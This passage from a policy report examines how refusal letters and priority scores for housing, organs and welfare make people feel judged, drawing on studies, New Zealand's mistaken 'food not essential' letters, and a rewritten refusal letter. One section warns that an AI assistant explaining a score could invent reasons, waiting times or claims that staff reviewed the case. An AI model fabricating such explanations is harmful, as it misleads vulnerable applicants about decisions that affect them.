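In a later study, 153 people compared staff and a program side by side. They slightly preferred staff when the two performed equally well, but preferred the program when it made fewer errors, showed less bias or communicated better.

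Participants rated accuracy as the most important quality for both staff and programs, and empathy as the least important. Those priorities are sensible for designing a queue, but they may be a poor guide to how people feel while waiting in one. Sarah Meredith, the liver patient who waited more than two years, objected to the formula and to staff telling her she wouldn't understand it. Someone imagining a well-run physiotherapy list has little reason to consider phone calls like hers.

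### Can job applicants stand in for people who need help?

Job applicants resemble people seeking scarce help more closely than most survey participants do. They disclose personal facts, somebody compares them with other people, and most of them don't get what they want. But they can usually apply elsewhere soon afterward. A patient can't easily join another country's liver transplant list, and a homeless person in San Francisco has only one city-run queue to join.

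Greater dependence could strengthen or weaken the reactions in these experiments. Someone with nowhere else to go might feel a careless refusal more deeply. Or they might care so much about the result that how the decision is made hardly matters to them. San Francisco's homeless applicants fit this second possibility better, since they complained more about housing than about how staff treated them.

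People also differ in the human evaluator they compare the machine with. Those who imagine a manager reviewing their work may picture someone reasonably attentive. A woman on welfare in Rotterdam might picture the investigator who went through her laundry, and Alice Wong pictured a doctor who would give up on her. An experiment that compares a machine with a decent human evaluator would miss any relief such people might feel at dealing with a machine.

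Online panels also leave out many recipients. Rolison and colleagues, for example, took only people who had completed at least 20 online studies and had approval rates of 98% or more. Such people have internet access and follow written instructions well, and they are much less likely to include someone living in a tent or a patient too ill to sit at a computer. Johnson and Zhang reached a broader group because their survey company recruited by mail, by phone and in person, and made an extra effort to reach poor households and people without internet access.

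A common objection to vignette experiments is that people are bad at predicting their feelings. The coffee shop study is a rare check on this, because participants answered the same questions before and after getting their feedback. The effect on status was almost the same both times (0.32 and 0.33), and the effect on respect grew from 0.34 to 0.43. But participants' distrust of the algorithm faded, and by the end they no longer trusted it significantly less than the supposed person. So they predicted some effects quite well and overestimated another. But they were only naming a coffee shop for a possible $1 bonus, and their guesses about losing a place on a housing list might be much worse.

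That study also took place before the release of ChatGPT. Many people have since grown used to getting advice and criticism from chatbots, and may find it less strange to have one evaluate them. They may also have learned what chatbots tend to get wrong.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that most of these experiments change who makes the decision but not the criteria. Many recipients who felt judged were objecting to a criterion. Tabitha Davis would presumably have objected to San Francisco's questions about sexual assault whether a caseworker or a computer added up her points.

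Real agencies also rarely rely on only a person or only a machine. In Allegheny County, a model produces the score, but a worker who may not understand it has to tell the applicant. An agency could randomly assign either a familiar caseworker or a stranger to deliver the result, without changing who gets help. It could then ask people above and below the cut-off whether they felt judged and whether they felt respected. Sallie Mae's experiment with student borrowers shows that an institution can run a trial on people with real scores.

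## How to explain a priority without implying worth

An office that can't house everyone still has to write to the people it turns down. A better letter could keep them from drawing a false conclusion about why they missed out, though it won't get them an apartment.

The research is a limited guide to writing such an explanation, because volunteers in most studies were reacting to invented refusals. The exceptions here involve German students who were waiting for real course topics, and two women in New Zealand who received a real refusal that gave the wrong reason.

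### Four ways to explain a refusal

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways of explaining a computer's decision. This table applies them to a housing score, using invented examples.

| Style | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact counted | "Your eviction added 1 point." |
| Sensitivity | What would have changed the result | "With one more year of homelessness, you would have had an offer." |
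| Case-based | What happened to the most similar person on record | "A woman with answers like yours came to no harm." |
| Demographic | How people in the same groups fared | "12% of women over 40 got an offer." |

In a lab, 19 people thought aloud about cases in which a computer had denied someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, bumped them from a flight, or frozen their bank account. One participant complained that relying on statistics was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another called an exact threshold "so mean" because she couldn't see why it was set there.

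Binns and colleagues then asked 325 people online to rate similar cases. Each person saw only one style of explanation, or none, and the style made little difference to the ratings. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal and rated the case-based explanation consistently worse than the sensitivity one. Someone on a housing list usually gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so the small difference in the first group is probably more realistic.

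The study can't show whether any style made people feel less judged. The researchers dropped their questions about how respectfully the person had been treated, because people found them hard to apply to an imaginary encounter with a computer. They did ask whether the person deserved the outcome. The answers correlated more strongly with ratings of fairness (0.69, where 1 is a perfect match) than with understanding (0.36), so people can understand a refusal and still think it undeserved.

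One woman in the lab agreed that a man deserved his result "given the way this computer model has judged his behaviour", but said that whether he really deserved it "remains to be seen". A good letter would help recipients make the same distinction between the model's result and what they really deserve.

Lab participants liked sensitivity explanations because these gave the person something to do. "Reject him, but give him alternatives," one said of a loan applicant. Such explanations don't transfer well to housing. Under the new Los Angeles questionnaire, an applicant with 13 points could truthfully be told that she would have reached the threshold of 17 if the police had locked her up for more than a day. Some participants were also more comfortable with a refusal when the person could have acted differently, so an explanation that is easy to act on can make the result look more like the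 person's fault.

### Does it help to call the process fair?

The easiest thing to add to a letter is a sentence saying the process was fair. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested such a statement on 329 students at a German university, who had listed the topics they wanted in their courses. The same program assigned the topics in all 39 courses. Some lecturers said an AI had assigned them, while others pretended to do it themselves, pausing for two or three minutes to make this believable. In about half the courses, the lecturer also told students twice that the process was fair.

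Students then rated how well they had been treated personally, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Told the process was fair | Told nothing about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed AI | 4.38 | 4.14 |
| Lecturer | 4.28 | 4.40 |

The statement had no measurable benefit. The researchers calculated that the ratings were about five times as likely if the statement had no effect as if it had one. It didn't change students' trust or outrage either. Whether students thought an AI or a lecturer had decided also made no difference, although people in the study by Chun and colleagues felt less respected by an AI. Perhaps sorting topics seems mechanical enough to leave to a computer. The students' ratings mostly followed how much they liked their topics.

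A course topic matters much less than an apartment. The students also rated how favorable the result was after they got it, so annoyance at the process could have lowered that rating. The lecturers only asserted that the process was fair, without giving students any reason to believe it.

Explaining a priority and letting people appeal it may help. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment on loan decisions in which explanations and the chance to contest a decision affected how fair people thought it was, while human oversight made little difference. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024), which puts the sample at 267 people, reports that oversight had an effect too. The experiment supports offering an appeal, but a person can think a decision is fair and still feel judged by it.

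Szafran and Bach also describe an experiment in which 446 North Americans imagined that their employer had too few places on a training course, and that either a manager or an algorithm chose who could go. Overall, participants felt more respected when a manager was involved. In another study, 478 people imagined being patients, including patients in need of an organ. They generally thought humans were better suited to decide, and some found the algorithm dehumanizing. Both studies varied who made the decision, not how it was explained, so they only weakly support naming a person in a letter.

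In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) suggest why an explanation might matter. They expect people to judge a system mainly by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong. They note that there is little research on these ideas, and their own project is still at an early stage.

None of these experiments sent different versions of a letter to people waiting for housing, treatment or benefits and asked whether they felt judged.

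### Indiana's housing script

Some offices put their explanations in a script, such as Indiana BoS CoC's *Coordinated Entry Assessment* (2025), which staff in most of Indiana follow when they interview homeless people. Before asking anything personal, staff explain what the interview is for, how to complain about discrimination, and that the person can skip questions or stop. Then they ask how the person is feeling and whether to continue.

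The script has staff tell applicants that they can't predict when a housing provider will get in touch, and later that the community doesn't have enough housing for everyone who needs it. An applicant who hears this beforehand has an explanation for a long silence other than her own failings. Staff could also tell applicants how long past waits have been, as San Francisco does by publishing a median. This would help applicants decide whether to take a bed in another town, without promising them the same wait.

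Staff also introduce the questions by saying that there are no right or wrong responses. This is kind, and true in the sense that nobody can fail. But they add that some housing is only for people who meet certain criteria, and that programs choose people by "a prioritization method", which the script doesn't explain. If the method counts an answer, an applicant who leaves it out could lose her place. A more accurate line would be "No answer will get you into trouble, but your answers can affect how soon we offer you housing."

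The script handles one sensitive question well. Staff read out five situations, including panhandling, struggling to meet basic needs and exchanging sex for food or shelter. The applicant says only whether any of them applies to anyone in her household, so she can answer truthfully without revealing which. The Los Angeles board reworded its questions for similar reasons, but Indiana's format also keeps the interviewer from learning which situation applies. The drawback is that the form doesn't distinguish a woman who is selling sex to survive from one who has panhandled.

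### Food as "not an essential need"

A vague explanation can leave people guessing even when it is true, but a false one can be worse, as New Zealand's welfare ministry has found more than once.

Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) describes a woman, whom it calls Grace, who asked for $20 for food in April 2021 because a vet bill had taken all her money. The operator refused, saying she had spent her last two grants on vet bills. The letter that followed gave a different reason, that food was "Not an essential need". Grace said she wasn't angry about the refusal but was shocked by "the content of the letter".

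The ministry replied that a computer had generated the letter after someone chose the wrong item from a drop-down menu, and that staff should never classify food as inessential. Grace said the explanation didn't make her feel any better, because she still needed the money. She applied again and got it.

The same thing happened in January 2026 to a student in Christchurch. Staff had told her she had reached her monthly limit of $100, but the reason given in her letter was that food was not an essential need. According to The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food ‘not an essential need’* (2026), the ministry apologized and said it was reminding staff to choose the correct reason.

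That September, 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) reported that the ministry had used this reason more than 8,000 times in six years. Graham Allpress, a ministry manager, said that staff had picked "the wrong decline code" in 0.094% of 8.5 million applications, but that this didn't mean the refusals themselves were wrong. He didn't apologize. Waatea News' *Food Is a Human Right* (2026) reports that the Child Poverty Action Group demanded an apology from the ministry.

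The ministry's percentage understates the problem because it includes successful applicants. Oliver (2026) reports in *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’* that the ministry approves 94% to 96% of food grants each year. If all 8.5 million applications were for food grants, about 2% of the people it refused got this reason.

Allpress's distinction between a code and a decision would matter to an auditor, but it doesn't help someone who has only the letter. She can easily infer that the ministry doesn't take her hunger seriously, which is a case of judgment by criterion even though the criterion didn't exist.

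The Ministry of Social Development's *Staff training and audits of case managers* (2026) gives the real rule, which is that applicants must have no other way to pay for food and must have used up their money on an essential expense. The student's letter could simply have stated her $100 limit. Grace's letter is harder to fix. Perhaps the person handling her case thought the vet bill wasn't essential and chose the closest menu item. An accurate letter would then have been a criticism of how she spent her money, which might have hurt more. But she could have replied that the animal needed treatment, whereas she had no useful reply to the letter she got.

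Neither woman had a priority score, since these grants depend on fixed conditions. But many scoring systems also attach reason codes, so the same mistake could happen there. The ministry relied on reminding staff, but it could also have removed that menu item for food applications, ideally in 2021.

### Rewriting a refusal letter

Suppose Marta, who sleeps in her car, applies to a city for a supportive apartment and gets a priority score of 14. The city, its figures and both versions of its letter are invented.

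| First draft | Revision |
|---|---|
| Our assessment shows that you are low priority. | We don't have an apartment for you right now. You are still on the waiting list. |
| Your needs are not severe enough to qualify. | You scored 14. The score estimates how likely a person is to come to serious harm in the next two years without housing. We use it because we try to house the people in most danger first. |
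| We give housing to the most vulnerable people. | From September to November, 400 people needed one of our 50 apartments. The 50 people who scored 17 or more got offers. From June to August we had 90 apartments, and people who scored 13 got offers. |
| An objective system made this decision. | The city council chose the questions and the points in March 2025. A computer added up your points, and Elena Ruiz in our office checked them. |
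| We have fully considered your circumstances. | The score leaves out a lot, including a child's illness and the death of someone close to you. It is often wrong about what will happen to a person. |
| You may apply again if your situation gets worse. | We have no hospital visits on record for you this year. If that is wrong, or you left something out, call Elena Ruiz at 555-0142. You don't have to say why you left it out. |
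| This decision is final. | You can appeal until January 15. Three people who haven't worked on your case will hear you within two weeks. They can change your score. |

In the first draft, "you are low priority" describes Marta, when the city only knows where her score fell among those of 400 applicants. Telling her to apply again if things get worse is practically asking her to come back after something terrible has happened. Tabitha Davis made the same complaint about San Francisco's system.

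Most of the revision is a set of proposals, and only a few parts have any evidence behind them.

| Part of the letter | What supports it |
|---|---|
| What the score measures, and why | Proposal |
| Numbers of people and apartments, and the moving cut-off | Proposal |
| Who chose the criteria | Proposal |
| What the score leaves out | Proposal, based on complaints from recipients |
| Facts the person can correct | Some evidence that explanations affect perceived fairness; otherwise a proposal |
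| An appeal | Some evidence from imaginary loan decisions |
| A named person to call | Weak evidence from studies of who decides |
| No claim that the process was fair | Evidence from students that such a claim doesn't help |
| A reason specific to this decision | Grace's account, and the student's similar letter |

The summer figures are the riskiest part. Marta will see from them that the same score would have got her an apartment a few months earlier, which is painful to learn. They are also her clearest proof that the refusal depended on the number of apartments and not only on her. A city could offer the figures only on request, but many people who need them wouldn't know to ask.

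The revision doesn't include a sentence such as "This is not a judgment of your worth." Marta may not have thought that it was, and a stranger's denial could suggest the idea to her. The Los Angeles board's addition of a similar reassurance to its question about HIV is some evidence for including one, but that reassurance explained why an interviewer was asking something so private. In a refusal it might sound defensive, and a city could test this by sending the letter with and without it.

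The letter also has to be true. If nobody checked Marta's points, Elena Ruiz's name shouldn't appear on it as though she had checked them, and if the appeal panel has never changed a score, offering a hearing wastes Marta's time. American kidney programs set a good example when they wrote to Black patients that a race-adjusted test had caused the delay.

### When the person asks "why am I lower?"

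A letter has to suit everyone who gets it, but an AI assistant could answer Marta's own questions at midnight, in her own language, as many times as she likes. To do this properly it needs the record of how the city calculated her score. With that, it might reply:

> You scored 14, and the lowest score that led to an offer was 17. Your points came from sleeping in your car, the time since you last had a home, your eviction and your health. We have no hospital visits on record for you this year. If that's wrong, I can send a correction to Elena Ruiz now. I can't see other people's answers, so I can't tell you how your situation compares with theirs. I also don't know when an apartment will come up.

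If Marta then mentions that her daughter is seriously ill, the assistant should tell her that the score is based on questions that don't cover this, and that the appeal panel can consider it, if the rules allow. It should offer to write down what she has said so that she doesn't have to repeat it.

A language model can produce a convincing reason whether or not it has the facts, so the greater danger is that it will say too much. The New Zealand ministry managed to send out thousands of false reasons with a drop-down menu. A chatbot could make up a different one for each applicant, which would be much harder to spot. It should not invent:

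- a reason that played no part in the calculation
- details about the people who ranked higher
- a waiting time, or the odds of winning an appeal
- human attention, such as "our team carefully reviewed your case"
- an assurance that the score ignores conduct or disability

If the assistant can't get a breakdown of the score, it should say so and pass the question to someone who can. This would improve on practice in Allegheny County, where some workers had to deliver scores they couldn't explain. These rules for an assistant are all proposals too.

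### The right to an explanation in the EU

Lenders in the United States already have to give the main reasons for refusing credit, and the EU Court of Justice has required explanations of automated credit checks under data protection law. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a broader right. People can ask an organization that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

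The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, as well as systems for credit scoring and emergency patient triage. But a program that only adds up points under fixed rules written by people is probably not an AI system under the Act. If Marta lived in the EU, she might therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her score, while someone ranked by a statistical model would have one. Article 86 also doesn't mention shortages, so an organization could perhaps comply without revealing how many apartments there were or how many people wanted them.

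An amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services until December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), but didn't change the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*).

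The right in Article 86 may formally apply already, because it is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems don't apply yet. As of December 2026, applicants can safely count on the right only from December 2, 2027.

### Could a kind letter hide a harsh rule?

Suppose Marta's city also takes four points off anyone a shelter has expelled for breaking its rules, and that without this deduction she would have scored 18 and got an apartment. Every sentence in the revised letter could still be true, but the letter would leave out the main reason she didn't get one.

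An honest letter to Marta would include the line "We took off 4 points because Harbor House ended your stay in May for breaking its curfew." She would probably read this as a judgment of her conduct, and she would be right. She could also contest the deduction, which she couldn't do if a gentler letter left out the reason. She may never have broken the curfew, or she may have missed it because of medication for a mental illness, in which case the deduction might be unlawful discrimination.

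No wording could have made it acceptable for Alabama's old ventilator criteria to exclude people because of an intellectual disability, but the blunt wording at least made it easy for advocates to complain.

Binns and colleagues raise a related worry, that some ways of explaining a decision could make it seem fairer by exploiting people's biases. An office that judges its letters by the number of complaints will be tempted to use such explanations. But a lack of complaints can be a bad sign, as it was among the Mexican families who attributed a faulty selection to luck. It would be better to ask recipients why they think they were refused and compare their answers with the record. If Marta wrongly thinks she lost points for her eviction, the letter has failed, even if she found it polite.

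### How much detail to give

The woman who called a threshold "so mean" had learned exactly where it lay. A long list of points could seem just as mean, especially to someone who has just described an assault and finds that it was worth 1 point. Any number would probably offend them. An office could instead name the main factors in the letter and give the points only to people who ask. An assistant could then go through the points one at a time and explain that they reflect how well each fact predicted harm, not how bad the experience was.

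Explaining a score in detail can also help people cheat. A lab participant warned that publishing an algorithm would encourage people "to work out how to game" it. Officials in Mexico and Jordan had similar fears about their poverty scores. The risk is greatest where nobody can check the answers, as with many questions about violence or drug use. It's smaller for facts that come from hospital or court records, so an office could be most open about those.

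Keeping the points secret doesn't prevent cheating, though; it limits cheating to applicants who know someone who understands the scoring. CJ Ross complained of this in San Francisco when the city had never published its points. Honest applicants who didn't know that their worst experiences counted toward their score had more to lose than people with a well-informed advocate.

An applicant will eventually ask an assistant what would have raised their score to 17. If the points are public, the assistant should answer truthfully, even if the answer is a night or two in jail. It can add that the assessment includes the question about jail because the answer helps to predict harm. If this sounds absurd to say to an applicant, the city may want to reconsider the question.

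### Drawing lots among similar cases

Marta's city could also change the ranking by housing the people with the highest scores and drawing lots for the remaining apartments among everyone with a mid-range score.

| Score | People | Offers with a cut-off of 17 | Expected offers with a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 17 to 19 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 12 to 16 | 90 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Under 12 | 260 | 0 | 0 |

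The draw divides 30 apartments among 120 people, so Marta's chance of an offer rises from zero to one in four. If the city held a draw every three months with the same odds, she would have about a 68% chance of an offer within a year. Under the cut-off, she would have no chance unless the city found more apartments, fewer people with higher scores applied or her own score went up.

The 30 people with scores of 17 to 19 lose out, because their chance of an offer falls from certain to the same one in four as everyone else in the draw. How bad this is depends on how accurate the score is. Even the new Los Angeles tool, which had a 60% success rate at predicting who would come to harm, probably did little better than a coin toss at distinguishing between people a few points apart. In that case, telling Marta that she lost a draw would be more accurate than telling her that 30 other people needed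 an apartment more.

A lottery might also hurt less, since nobody can read losing a draw as a judgment of them. One lab participant, quoting a Batman villain, suggested that "the fair thing would be to just do it completely randomly". Many parents in Johnson and Zhang's survey disliked a lottery for tutors because it could miss the neediest students. That objection is much stronger against a lottery among all 400 applicants than against one among applicants whose scores barely differ.

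Marta could still take the draw as proof that nobody had bothered to look at her case. The city would have to explain that it had looked and found no good way to choose between her and 119 others. The draw also just moves the problem down the list, because someone who scores 11 doesn't get a ticket and will want to know why.
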